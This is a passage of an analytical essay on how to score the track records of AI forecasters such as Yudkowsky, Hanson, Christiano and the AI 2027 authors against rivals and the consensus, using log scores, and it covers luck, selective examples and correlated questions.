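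Christiano had reached a somewhat different verdict a year earlier, in the comments under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He denied that Yudkowsky had "an unambiguous upper hand", but thought Yudkowsky's view looked better than Hanson's on their overall disagreements of 2008. He gave weight to two topics that barely appear in 1a3orn's list. The first was optimism about AI progress, on which Hanson had done badly. The second was whether progress would come from general methods or from engineering for each separate domain, on which Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked "unusually good" and Hanson "typical".

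Christiano used words like "unusually" and "typical," which compare each man with other people as well as with his rival. If Hanson was typical on general methods, Yudkowsky's lead over him there is also a lead over the field. On optimism, part of Yudkowsky's lead comes from Hanson being worse than most. Christiano was giving his impression and didn't say whom he had in mind, but he did address how each man compared with the field, which a score against a rival doesn't measure.

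He was particularly scathing about how Hanson arrived at his forecast that human-level AI was about 300 years away. Hanson had asked researchers in various subfields how far their field had come towards human level in the past 20 years. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for instance, gave 5% for reasoning by analogy. At that rate, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. In 2022, Christiano tried ten puzzles of the type Mitchell studied on an OpenAI model, and it got only one wrong.

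Christiano thought the evidence was going against Yudkowsky's idea of a small team taking over the world, because AI projects had grown to billion-dollar scale and the most impressive results increasingly came from the biggest ones. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3, and that small teams often beat large ones in software. Christiano answered that the teams on those models had been even smaller, probably under ten people each, but that neither model came close to taking over the world. In March 2023 another commenter, Zack Davis, counted about 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his earlier view and said he had moved away from it, though he still expected small groups to stay no more than about a year behind the leaders.

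Habryka was more generous. He thought Hanson deserved to lose many points to Yudkowsky, but that both had performed "vastly above baseline" for technological forecasting because they had recognized the importance of AI so early. If he is right, the loser of the debate could still be one of the best forecasters of his time. But Habryka's baseline is even vaguer than Christiano's, and if it means the general public, it is easy to beat.

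Davis doubted that such judgments could count as a track record. He offered an example that favored Yudkowsky. Hanson had predicted that AI able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before" AI able to use random human writings, and language models seem to have proved him wrong. But Davis said asking whose worldview was "less surprised" was too subjective, because a person who can rationalize a view can almost as easily rationalize the claim that it was unsurprised.

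Davis was right that this isn't a track record. 1a3orn and Christiano both know the subject well, but they disagreed about the overall winner, mainly because they chose and weighted the topics differently. Both chose their topics after learning what had happened. The test works better on single claims where Yudkowsky and Hanson said nearly opposite things. Hardly anyone who reads the passages on Cyc today would say Hanson won that item. For less clear claims, several people could read the passages separately and estimate the probability each man would have given. The spread of their estimates would show how much the score depends on interpretation.

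### What a rival can't reveal

Even perfect agreement about Yudkowsky and Hanson would leave open whether either had beaten informed contemporaries. If p is the probability that Yudkowsky gave to what happened, r is Hanson's and q is the consensus's, then:

log₂(p / r) = log₂(p / q) − log₂(r / q)

Yudkowsky's credit against Hanson is his credit against the consensus minus Hanson's. If he leads Hanson by two bits, he could have beaten the consensus by two bits while Hanson matched it, or matched it while Hanson did two bits worse. Both could also have done worse than the consensus, Hanson by two bits more. To find out which, a scorer needs to know what AI researchers believed in 2008.

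Most AI researchers probably didn't expect Lenat's Cyc database to become essential. Hanson complained that earlier researchers had been "too comfortable starting every project over from scratch", which suggests that few of them were building on Cyc. Yudkowsky observed at the time that AI builders had no standard store of knowledge to buy off the shelf. Four years later, only 21% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose logic-based AI as a likely contributor to human-level machines. None of this evidence gives a probability, but 80% to 95% seems a reasonable range for the chance researchers would have given Cyc of failing to become essential.

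The record on computing power is thinner and mixed. Hanson described his view as close to the "usual lore" among older AI researchers, and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts on the computing power of the brain. But only 37% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents selected faster hardware, even though the survey came after the ImageNet result. The consensus probability that the biggest advances of the next 15 years would depend on vastly more computing power could have been anywhere from 10% to 80%.

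The table also includes rough probabilities inferred from the two men's statements. For the failure of Cyc, it gives Yudkowsky 95% to 99% and Hanson 40% to 70%. For the importance of computing power, it gives Yudkowsky 10% to 30% and Hanson 50% to 80%.

| Item | Yudkowsky against Hanson | Yudkowsky against the field | Hanson against the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc fails | +0.4 to +1.3 bits | 0 to +0.3 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
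| Computing power is central | −3.0 to −0.7 | −3.0 to +1.6 | −0.7 to +3.0 |

Yudkowsky beats Hanson on Cyc mainly because Hanson held an unusual view. Yudkowsky gains almost nothing against the field, which probably agreed with him. Hanson clearly beats Yudkowsky on computing power, but either man's score against the field could be positive or negative. Hanson may have seen something most researchers missed, or repeated what older researchers told him. Textbooks, grant proposals and conference talks from around 2008 could narrow the range of possible scores by showing what researchers expected from faster hardware.

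### How much of the takeoff dispute is settled?

As of October 2026, neither man's predicted takeoff has happened. No AI has left the rest of the world behind within weeks, and the world economy isn't doubling every few months. This is weak evidence about who was right, because both were vague about dates. Yudkowsky held in the debate that nobody knew which decade the takeoff would happen in. If he had given his kind of takeoff a 15% chance of happening by now and Hanson had given it 1%, Yudkowsky would score only 0.22 bits worse than Hanson. Hanson's own prediction also has a long time left to come true, since *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* reports that he still thinks human-level AI could take a hundred years.

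The years before a takeoff are easier to judge. In the basement scenario, a small team with modest hardware goes from obscurity to overwhelming power. The leading AI developers are large companies with enormous computing budgets, and the public has been using their products for years. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that companies were selling their AI coding tools to everyone rather than keeping them for their own use, and that this was much more like Hanson's story. Yudkowsky has conceded that AI abilities grew a lot without self-improvement. He now finds it more plausible that AI will spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any sudden takeoff.

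Even with that concession, a large company could still pull away from its rivals within weeks once its AI does most of the research. Yudkowsky would then have been wrong about the basement but right about the speed. Christiano expects something like the explosive growth inside AI development that Yudkowsky described, but over years instead of months, with huge amounts of computing power, and with much of the profit going to chip and data-centre companies. When Habryka classed him as closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson on speed, Christiano disagreed and added that neither man had been at all concrete about it in the debate.

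A takeoff lasting two years would probably restart the same argument. If one month stands for Yudkowsky's "weeks" and ten years for Hanson's transition, the midpoint on a ratio scale is about eleven months, so two years would be closer to Hanson. But Hanson meant the world economy and Yudkowsky meant the abilities of a single AI, and the economy could lag well behind. People who want credit for the outcome should say now which quantity they mean and how fast it would have to rise.

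For now, a scorer can credit Yudkowsky for his doubts about Cyc, and Hanson for expecting AI designs to converge, improvements to spread, and computing power to matter. The question of whether AI or brain emulation would come first is nearly settled in Yudkowsky's favor. Hanson's picture of many large projects competing for customers fits the period so far, but it is too early to score whether one project will eventually leave the others behind, or how quickly.

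## Numerical forecasts since 2021: the Olympiad bet, benchmarks and AI 2027

In November 2021, while Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about takeoff, they looked for a question about the next few years on which they disagreed and could both state a probability. They chose whether an AI would do well enough for a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six hard problems over two days. Other people recorded probabilities for much the same event, so this is a rare case where a scorer doesn't have to infer either side's beliefs from essays.

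### The Olympiad bet

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16% when Yudkowsky didn't revise it. Christiano worked out the stakes in advance. If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, on him. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. A silver medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, because Christiano considered silver or bronze much more likely than gold.

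In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had solved the same five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the company's model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025).

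Whether this settled the bet depended on the wording. A competition called the IMO Grand Challenge required the winning AI to be open-source, but Yudkowsky had said from the start that he was forecasting the ability, not its publication. The deadlines also differed. Yudkowsky's was the end of 2025, while Christiano said in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* that he had meant an AI built before that year's contest. Christiano eventually confirmed that the answer was yes, so Yudkowsky gets the bit.

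The open-source condition matters when choosing a reference forecast. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* (2021) kept that condition, so its users were answering a harder question than Yudkowsky was. Three months after the gold medals, the question was still open, with a median forecast of June 2026.

A better match comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to what happened at the Olympiad and the domain experts gave 8.6%. Among readers of Christiano's post, one gave 30%, another set up the play-money prediction market, and a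 third soon bet its price down from 58% to 40%.

| Reference | Date | Chance of gold | Yudkowsky (16%) | Christiano (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | +2.80 bits | +1.80 bits |
| Domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| One reader | 2022 | 30% | −0.91 | −1.91 |
| Play-money market | 2022 | 40–58% | −1.86 to −1.32 | −2.86 to −2.32 |

Although Christiano lost the bet, his forecast was far better than the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky's winning forecast was worse than that of a new market with few traders. One reader believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would have sided with him. If both were right, Yudkowsky's forecast was better than that of most AI academics but worse than that of most people working in deep learning.

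The tournament figures need some adjustment because participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, by which time one of the four Olympiads had passed without a gold medal. If Yudkowsky's 16% was spread evenly over the four contests, about 12% was left for the last three, and his lead falls to 2.4 bits over the superforecasters and 0.5 bits over the experts. But the participants had also seen several more months of progress than he had.

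The 2.3% is also less reliable than it looks. The tournament asked for the year in which an AI would win gold. On a similar question about advanced AI, according to Hadshar, participants gave the years by which the chance would reach 5%, 50% and 95%. If the Olympiad question worked the same way, 2.3% is below the lowest probability they were asked about, so it depends on the curve an analyst fitted to their answers. The expert figure may rest on very few people, since only nine domain experts answered the question about advanced AI.

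Christiano originally wrote that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won. A reader called this far too strong, because neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested an increase of about 5%. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He described the bet as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous. Even if 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.05 bits per question like this, so it would take about 87 such questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in his favor.

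Luck with the problems also played a part. Epoch AI points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. One more hard problem would probably have kept both models below gold. Christiano had foreseen that some years' problems would suit AI, so he went as high as 8% on an AI winning gold but gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. The second forecast seems to have held up, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for it, so it can't be used to score Christiano against him.

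### One insight, many questions

The Olympiad result was one of several AI surprises in the 2022 tournament. Participants also forecast scores on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Language models did much better on all three than either group had expected, though the domain experts' forecasts were closer.

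| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | +1.20 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | +1.80 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | +1.11 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | +1.90 |

The experts' total is 6 bits, which would favor their probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. That ratio is far too high because the four forecasts weren't independent. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have raised all of them.

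A made-up example shows how large the exaggeration can be. Suppose AI progress over the next two years will be either fast or slow. If it is fast, AI systems have an 80% chance of reaching some high score on each of ten benchmarks, and if it is slow, 10%. The consensus probability of fast progress is 20%, which implies a 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%, chance for each benchmark. Fay thinks fast progress is 60% likely, which implies 52%. Progress turns out to be fast, and AI systems reach the high score on eight of the ten benchmarks.

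Adding up Fay's bits question by question gives 8 × log₂(52/24) + 2 × log₂(48/76), or 7.6 bits, which corresponds to odds of nearly 200 to 1. But Fay disagreed with the consensus only about how likely fast progress was. To score her properly, we have to compare the probabilities that each side gave to the whole pattern of ten results. Eight passes are almost impossible if progress is slow, so the ratio of those probabilities is close to the ratio of her 60% for fast progress to the consensus's 20%. She therefore gets about log₂(60/20), or 1.58 bits, and would get about the same for a hundred benchmarks.

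When benchmark results come out one after another, forecasters can learn from the early ones. If their consensus is still too low after that, they have made a further mistake, and someone who keeps beating it earns further credit. This seems to have happened with the forecasts on MATH, MMLU and other benchmarks that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned from the forecasting company Hypermind in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the results fell in "the far right tail" of what forecasters had predicted. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected much of their error, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Someone who leaned towards fast progress in both years therefore deserves credit against the superforecasters for both, but against the researchers mostly for the first.

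The AI experts may have outperformed the superforecasters because they knew something the superforecasters didn't, or because specialists are usually optimistic about their own field and AI was the one field where optimism proved right. In the same tournament, climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but their forecasts were further from the actual results. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

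On the 38 questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with how dangerous participants thought AI or other threats were, so accuracy on benchmark questions is little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to adopt.

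Some forecasts from the institute's expert panel, LEAP, also look slow. The panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in 2026 that the best systems were probably level already. Parity falls short of the win the panel was forecasting, so 2028 may prove about right, but 2033 now looks very late. The superforecasters expected the fastest progress this time, which is a reason not to shift all their estimates about AI toward faster progress.

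By the end of 2024, another group of forecasters had largely stopped leaning towards slow progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered an online survey by AI Digest around the start of 2025. Their forecasts were close on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Anyone who had learned from earlier surprises to forecast above the consensus would have done better on some of these questions and worse on others.

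### AI 2027 against the forecasts of early 2025

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the detailed scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with Kokotajlo as lead author. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. It includes enough dated numbers for readers to check its forecasts.

The AI Futures Project checked its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. The overall figure for 2025 was about 65%, which the group raised to about 75% in July 2026. The 65% figure was averaged by category to keep computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, from dominating. This made the scenario look worse, since a plain average of all 15 would have given 75%. The group chose this method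 to guard against the problem in Fay's case, where many related questions count as separate successes.

The 65% is an outcome score. For a comparison with informed contemporaries, the AI Digest survey supplies forecasts of two of the same quantities.

On coding, AI 2027's forecast was less accurate than the survey's. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The survey's median forecast was 88% by the end of the year, which implies about 80% in mid-2025 if progress was steady. Both forecasts were too high, AI 2027's by 10.5 points and the survey's by about 5.5.

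AI 2027 predicted revenue clearly better than the survey did. It predicted that the leading company would reach $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. Even if all of the predicted $16 billion had been OpenAI's, the survey would have been about $4 billion short, twice AI 2027's error. Some of this advantage came from timing, because AI 2027 appeared a few months after people began answering the survey, and the survey gave respondents an OpenAI revenue figure from August 2024 as a starting point.

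A forecast that overestimates progress can still be more accurate than a consensus that underestimates it by more. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the survey's median was 62% and the best system scored 82%. Someone who had predicted 95% would have been 13 points too high but still closer than the median, which was 20 points too low. Cotra finished third out of the 421. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

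The same reasoning gives a threshold for AI 2027 as a whole. If the world moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario was too fast by a factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54. A consensus that expected 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, of the scenario's pace would have been too slow by the same factor. AI 2027 beats any consensus that expected less than 42% and loses to any that expected between 42% and 100%. If the true figure is 75% rather than 65%, the threshold rises to 56%. On SWE-bench, the survey's median implied about 62% of AI 2027's pace, which is above both thresholds.

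But the people who took the survey were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They resemble the community that AI 2027 came from much more than the researchers who responded to AI Impacts in December 2024, whose median for the same milestone was 2042. If the milestone arrives in 2030, AI 2027's forecast of late 2027 will be about two or three years early and the researchers' median 12 years late. AI 2027 will be closer for any arrival before about 2035. But it would deserve little credit relative to the survey's respondents, whose median was already 2030.

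It is also unclear who should get the credit. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If the world keeps moving at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace, some of the authors' own forecasts may prove more accurate than the scenario. The authors can be scored only on the probabilities they stated individually.

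The scenario's qualitative descriptions did better than its numbers, and the group judged most of them to be on schedule. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because one passage described companies training a model to follow a written list of principles, which they were already doing when the scenario came out. The group admitted that this was "an easy one". By contrast, the scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the group later put the real gap at no more than two.

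### Credit before the outcome

Many forecasters claim credit before their forecasts have resolved, on the grounds that the consensus has moved towards them. Yudkowsky did this in May 2022, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could handle language and play video games. Metaculus users moved their date for weakly general AI much closer. Yudkowsky wrote that people had needed "an obvious whack on the head" to reach a conclusion they could have reached earlier, and added, "I didn't update off this."

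In the comments under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about Metaculus. Gato combined components that researchers had already published, so it shouldn't have surprised a well-informed forecaster. But Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, had a good reason to update. The question required one system to do several unrelated things, and he had doubted that anybody would bother to build one. Gato showed that somebody would, so he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. He had changed his mind about what researchers would choose to work on, which Yudkowsky's reasoning about the technology didn't settle.

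Yudkowsky hadn't published a date for the consensus to move towards. The closest he came was a remark, quoted in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, that his behavior seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". The Metaculus median before Gato, around 2042, was also before 2050, so his published words don't show that he was years ahead of Metaculus, though he may have been.

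For a forecaster who did leave a number, interim credit has a reasonable formula. Let p be the forecaster's probability for an event, q₀ the consensus at the time and q₁ the consensus now. Treating the current consensus as the best available estimate, the credit the forecaster can expect is:

Provisional credit = q₁ × log₂(p / q₀) + (1 − q₁) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q₀))

Ben gave the game-playing program 60% when the consensus gave it 20%. If the consensus has since risen to 50%, his provisional credit is 0.5 × 1.58 − 0.5 × 1, or +0.29 bits. If it has risen only to 30%, his credit is −0.22 bits. He breaks even at about 39%. A forecaster can therefore score below zero even when the consensus moves toward them, because the new consensus may still imply that their forecast was too extreme. When the event resolves, the final score should replace the provisional one, since adding them would count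 the same forecast twice.

The formula is only as reliable as the current consensus, which can reverse. According to Hadshar, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 2028 on 31 October 2022. (The dates between 2036 and 2043 that artifex gave for 2022 probably belong to Metaculus's stricter question about general AI, whose median was then 2040.) By November 2025 the median for weakly general AI was November 2027, but in July 2026 it was August 2028. A forecaster who gained credit in late 2025 because the consensus had moved towards their early date would have lost some of that credit within eight months.

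Median dates are awkward for awarding interim credit because they shift even when nothing happens. If people think an event has the same chance of happening each year until it arrives, their median always stays the same distance away, so it slips by a month every month. This would produce an eight-month slip between November 2025 and July 2026, so the actual slip of nine months may not reflect any evidence against early arrival. On the same assumption, a median of 2028 in late 2022 would have drifted to about 2032 by July 2026. It stayed at 2028, so Metaculus users had become considerably more optimistic about AI progress. Probabilities for a fixed deadline, such as the end of 2030, are a better basis for interim credit.

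Yudkowsky himself suggested a good test when he wondered whether Metaculus should forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. A platform could ask what probability its users will give in 2029 to some later event, and score the answers like any other forecasts. People who think the crowd updates too slowly could then earn credit for saying so in advance, and would lose credit if the crowd didn't move or moved the other way.

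In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 1%, and the five domain experts who answered gave a median of 9%. If he affirms it by then, the experts will score 3.2 bits better than the superforecasters, and if he doesn't, they will score 0.12 bits worse.

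## Luck, selective examples and incentives to be contrarian

Someone who in 2022 gave a 50% chance that Bostrom would make the affirmation by 2030 would score 5.6 bits against the superforecasters if he does. A score that high might mean the person understood AI better than the superforecasters did, or that many people made bold predictions and this one happened to come true.

### The best of many

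Suppose 50 people each make a different contrarian call, and each call has a 5% chance of coming true, which is also the consensus probability. If the events are independent, the chance that all 50 people are wrong is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one is right, although none of them has any special knowledge. If they all forecast 60%, each person who turns out to be right scores log₂(60/5), or about 3.6 bits, above the consensus, and everyone else scores about 1.2 bits below it. The press will interview the two or three who were right, even though the group as a whole can expect to lose about 50 bits.

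A scorer who picks the highest of n scores should subtract log₂(n) bits from it. If the consensus is right, a forecaster has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting 20 times ahead of it. With 50 such forecasters, the best must be 1,000 times ahead for the same limit to apply. The deduction for 50 people is 5.6 bits, which is more than the 4.3 bits anyone can score on an event the consensus put at 5%. If each person makes two independent calls on such events, the chance that anyone gets both right is only about 12%, and a person who does can score up to 8.6 bits, or 3 bits after the deduction.

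The count should include everyone who would have attracted the same attention by being right. Yudkowsky listed people he had noticed making correct bold predictions, so he chose Hassabis and Amodei partly because they had succeeded. Nobody has counted the founders and researchers who bet just as boldly on other approaches. But a rough count is enough, since doubling it lowers the winner's score by only one more bit.

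A second round of forecasts is a better test. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) notes that the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave superforecaster status to its top 2%. About 70% of one year's superforecasters kept the status the next year, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). If luck alone had decided the rankings and the cut-off had stayed the same, only about 2% would have kept it. Few people who made a famous prediction about AI have faced a comparable second test.

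### Economists who called the extremes

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hunch predict them often and so are right about more of them.

Suppose a boom comes in two years out of 20. A hasty forecaster who predicts a boom in ten of those years, chosen at random, will average one hit and nine false alarms. A careful forecaster predicts one boom, with a 60% chance of being right. The hasty forecaster has more hits on average but, counting missed booms, is wrong in about ten of the 20 years, compared with about two for the careful one.

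Denrell and Fang supported the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasts. Every six months, about 50 economists predict figures such as inflation and unemployment for the survey. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, reports that Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an extreme outcome as one at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with better records on extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, was the least accurate. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

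One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people had money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. He was right, and the newspaper ranked him first that year. In the previous two rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A critic on the investors' website Daily Speculations objected that three years was a short period and that the result was partly built into the method, since forecasters who often stray far from the average will get more extreme forecasts right but will usually make larger errors. The first objection is fair. The second describes the mechanism Denrell and Fang had in mind, and if that mechanism works almost automatically, it should work in any field where the average forecast is reasonably good.

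It is also unclear why the economists made bold forecasts. Denrell said he and Fang chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) studied the newspaper's panel because earlier research had suggested that professionals may have reasons to make more extreme forecasts than accuracy requires. Some of the bold economists may have been seeking attention, which would make their record a poor guide to their judgment.

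According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang thinks the warning also applies to people who foresee a wildly successful technology. It probably applies to anyone known for a single hit, such as expecting deep learning to work. It applies less to someone who has beaten the recorded consensus of the time over many questions, because a total score in bits subtracts for false alarms, which a list of hits leaves out. The economists' consensus was also good, since those closest to it were the most accurate. In AI, by contrast, forecasters underestimated progress on one benchmark after another in the early 2020s, so people who expected faster progress could be right repeatedly without being reckless.

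### How many questions it takes

Even when a scorer counts every miss, luck can dominate a short list. Suppose each event on a list has a true chance of 30%. The forecaster says 30% every time and the consensus says 20%. He gains log₂(30/20), or 0.585 bits, when an event happens and loses 0.193 bits when it doesn't:

Expected gain per question = 0.3 × 0.585 − 0.7 × 0.193 = 0.041 bits

Standard deviation per question = (0.585 + 0.193) × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.356 bits

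The expected total gain grows in proportion to n, the number of questions, while the random variation in the total grows only with √n. The expected gain reaches two standard errors when n = (2 × 0.356 / 0.041)², or about 300 independent questions. With that many questions, the forecaster has about a 50% chance of a gain that large. An 80% chance requires about 600 questions. After ten questions, he will be behind the consensus 38% of the time, even though his probabilities are exactly right.

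The reputation test for two experts is quicker, taking about 106 of these questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. But it assumes that either the forecaster or the consensus is exactly right, while the two-standard-error rule only tests whether the lead is larger than chance would normally produce. Both methods need far fewer questions when the disagreements are larger. If the true chance is 60%, the forecaster gives 60% and the consensus gives 20%, the expected gain reaches two standard errors after about 21 questions. A scorer with little time or few records should therefore choose the questions on which the forecaster and the consensus differed most, without looking at the outcomes.

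These numbers assume independent questions, but claims about AI often come from a single thesis, as Fay's forecasts for ten benchmarks did. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions count as only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 questions count as fewer than ten, and adding more can never raise the total above ten. Witkowski and colleagues give the extreme case of events that are "identical copies", where only the first adds information.

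The remedy is to group claims by the belief behind them and check whether each claim could have failed even if that belief was true. For example, if a forecaster correctly believed that larger language models would keep improving, a prediction of better translation could hardly have failed. A prediction that developers would sell their best models to the public could still have failed, because it also depended on what companies chose to do, so it deserves a partly separate score.

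### Choosing which forecasts to count

People usually look up old forecasts after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly this can mislead. In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes drawn from a bell curve, one forecaster used everything predictable about each outcome. A second had the same information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the second forecaster's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the second had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

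Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened. For AI, this means finding every time someone predicted a breakthrough and checking how often it happened. Asking who foresaw AlphaGo selects cases by outcome, which favors people who were always predicting breakthroughs.

Critics of forecasters also choose their examples selectively. To argue that the economist Nouriel Roubini, famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, was often wrong, Keohane listed three later misses, including a forecast that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009, though it ended the year just under $80. Three misses show that Roubini can be wrong, but not how often he is.

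Garfinkel was open about selecting Yudkowsky's misses. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he said he picked predictions that he thought people underappreciated and that suggested a bias towards holding dramatic views too confidently. He worried that newcomers were taking Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom on trust without knowing how much other people's views varied. He said a comprehensive survey "would surely give a more positive impression", but hoped his examples were enough to show that the record was at least pretty mixed.

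A few serious misses, like those Garfinkel collected from Yudkowsky, can refute a claim that someone is reliably right. But Garfinkel also concluded that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than other smart people who had thought hard about AI risk. To support that with track records, he would have needed to look just as hard for those people's misses. Habryka made this objection, saying that he could write an even more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, and that readers would end up marking down only the person whose misses someone had collected.

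Habryka also complained about the age of the examples. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another participant replied that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from a track record. Habryka answered that people who visibly learn from a mistake are less likely to repeat it. The other participant is right that the score should still include the failed predictions. Habryka has a point that the score may be a weaker guide to Yudkowsky's judgment today, though Garfinkel doubted that Yudkowsky had taken these particular mistakes into account.

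Selection can happen within a single passage. Garfinkel quoted a 2001 forecast that the institute's AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He left out the next sentence, which called this "only a guess" and said it depended heavily on funding. Habryka thought the range sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. Yudkowsky would have assigned at most 10% probability to the actual outcome if he was 90% sure of the range, or up to 30% if he was 70% sure. The omitted caveat could therefore reduce his loss by log₂(30/10), or 1.58 bits.

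Honest people can reach opposite results from the same record. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events a 60% chance when the consensus is 20%, and eight of them happen. An admirer who lists five hits gets a score of +7.9 bits, while a critic who lists five misses gets −5 bits. The score for all 20 forecasts is about +0.7 bits.

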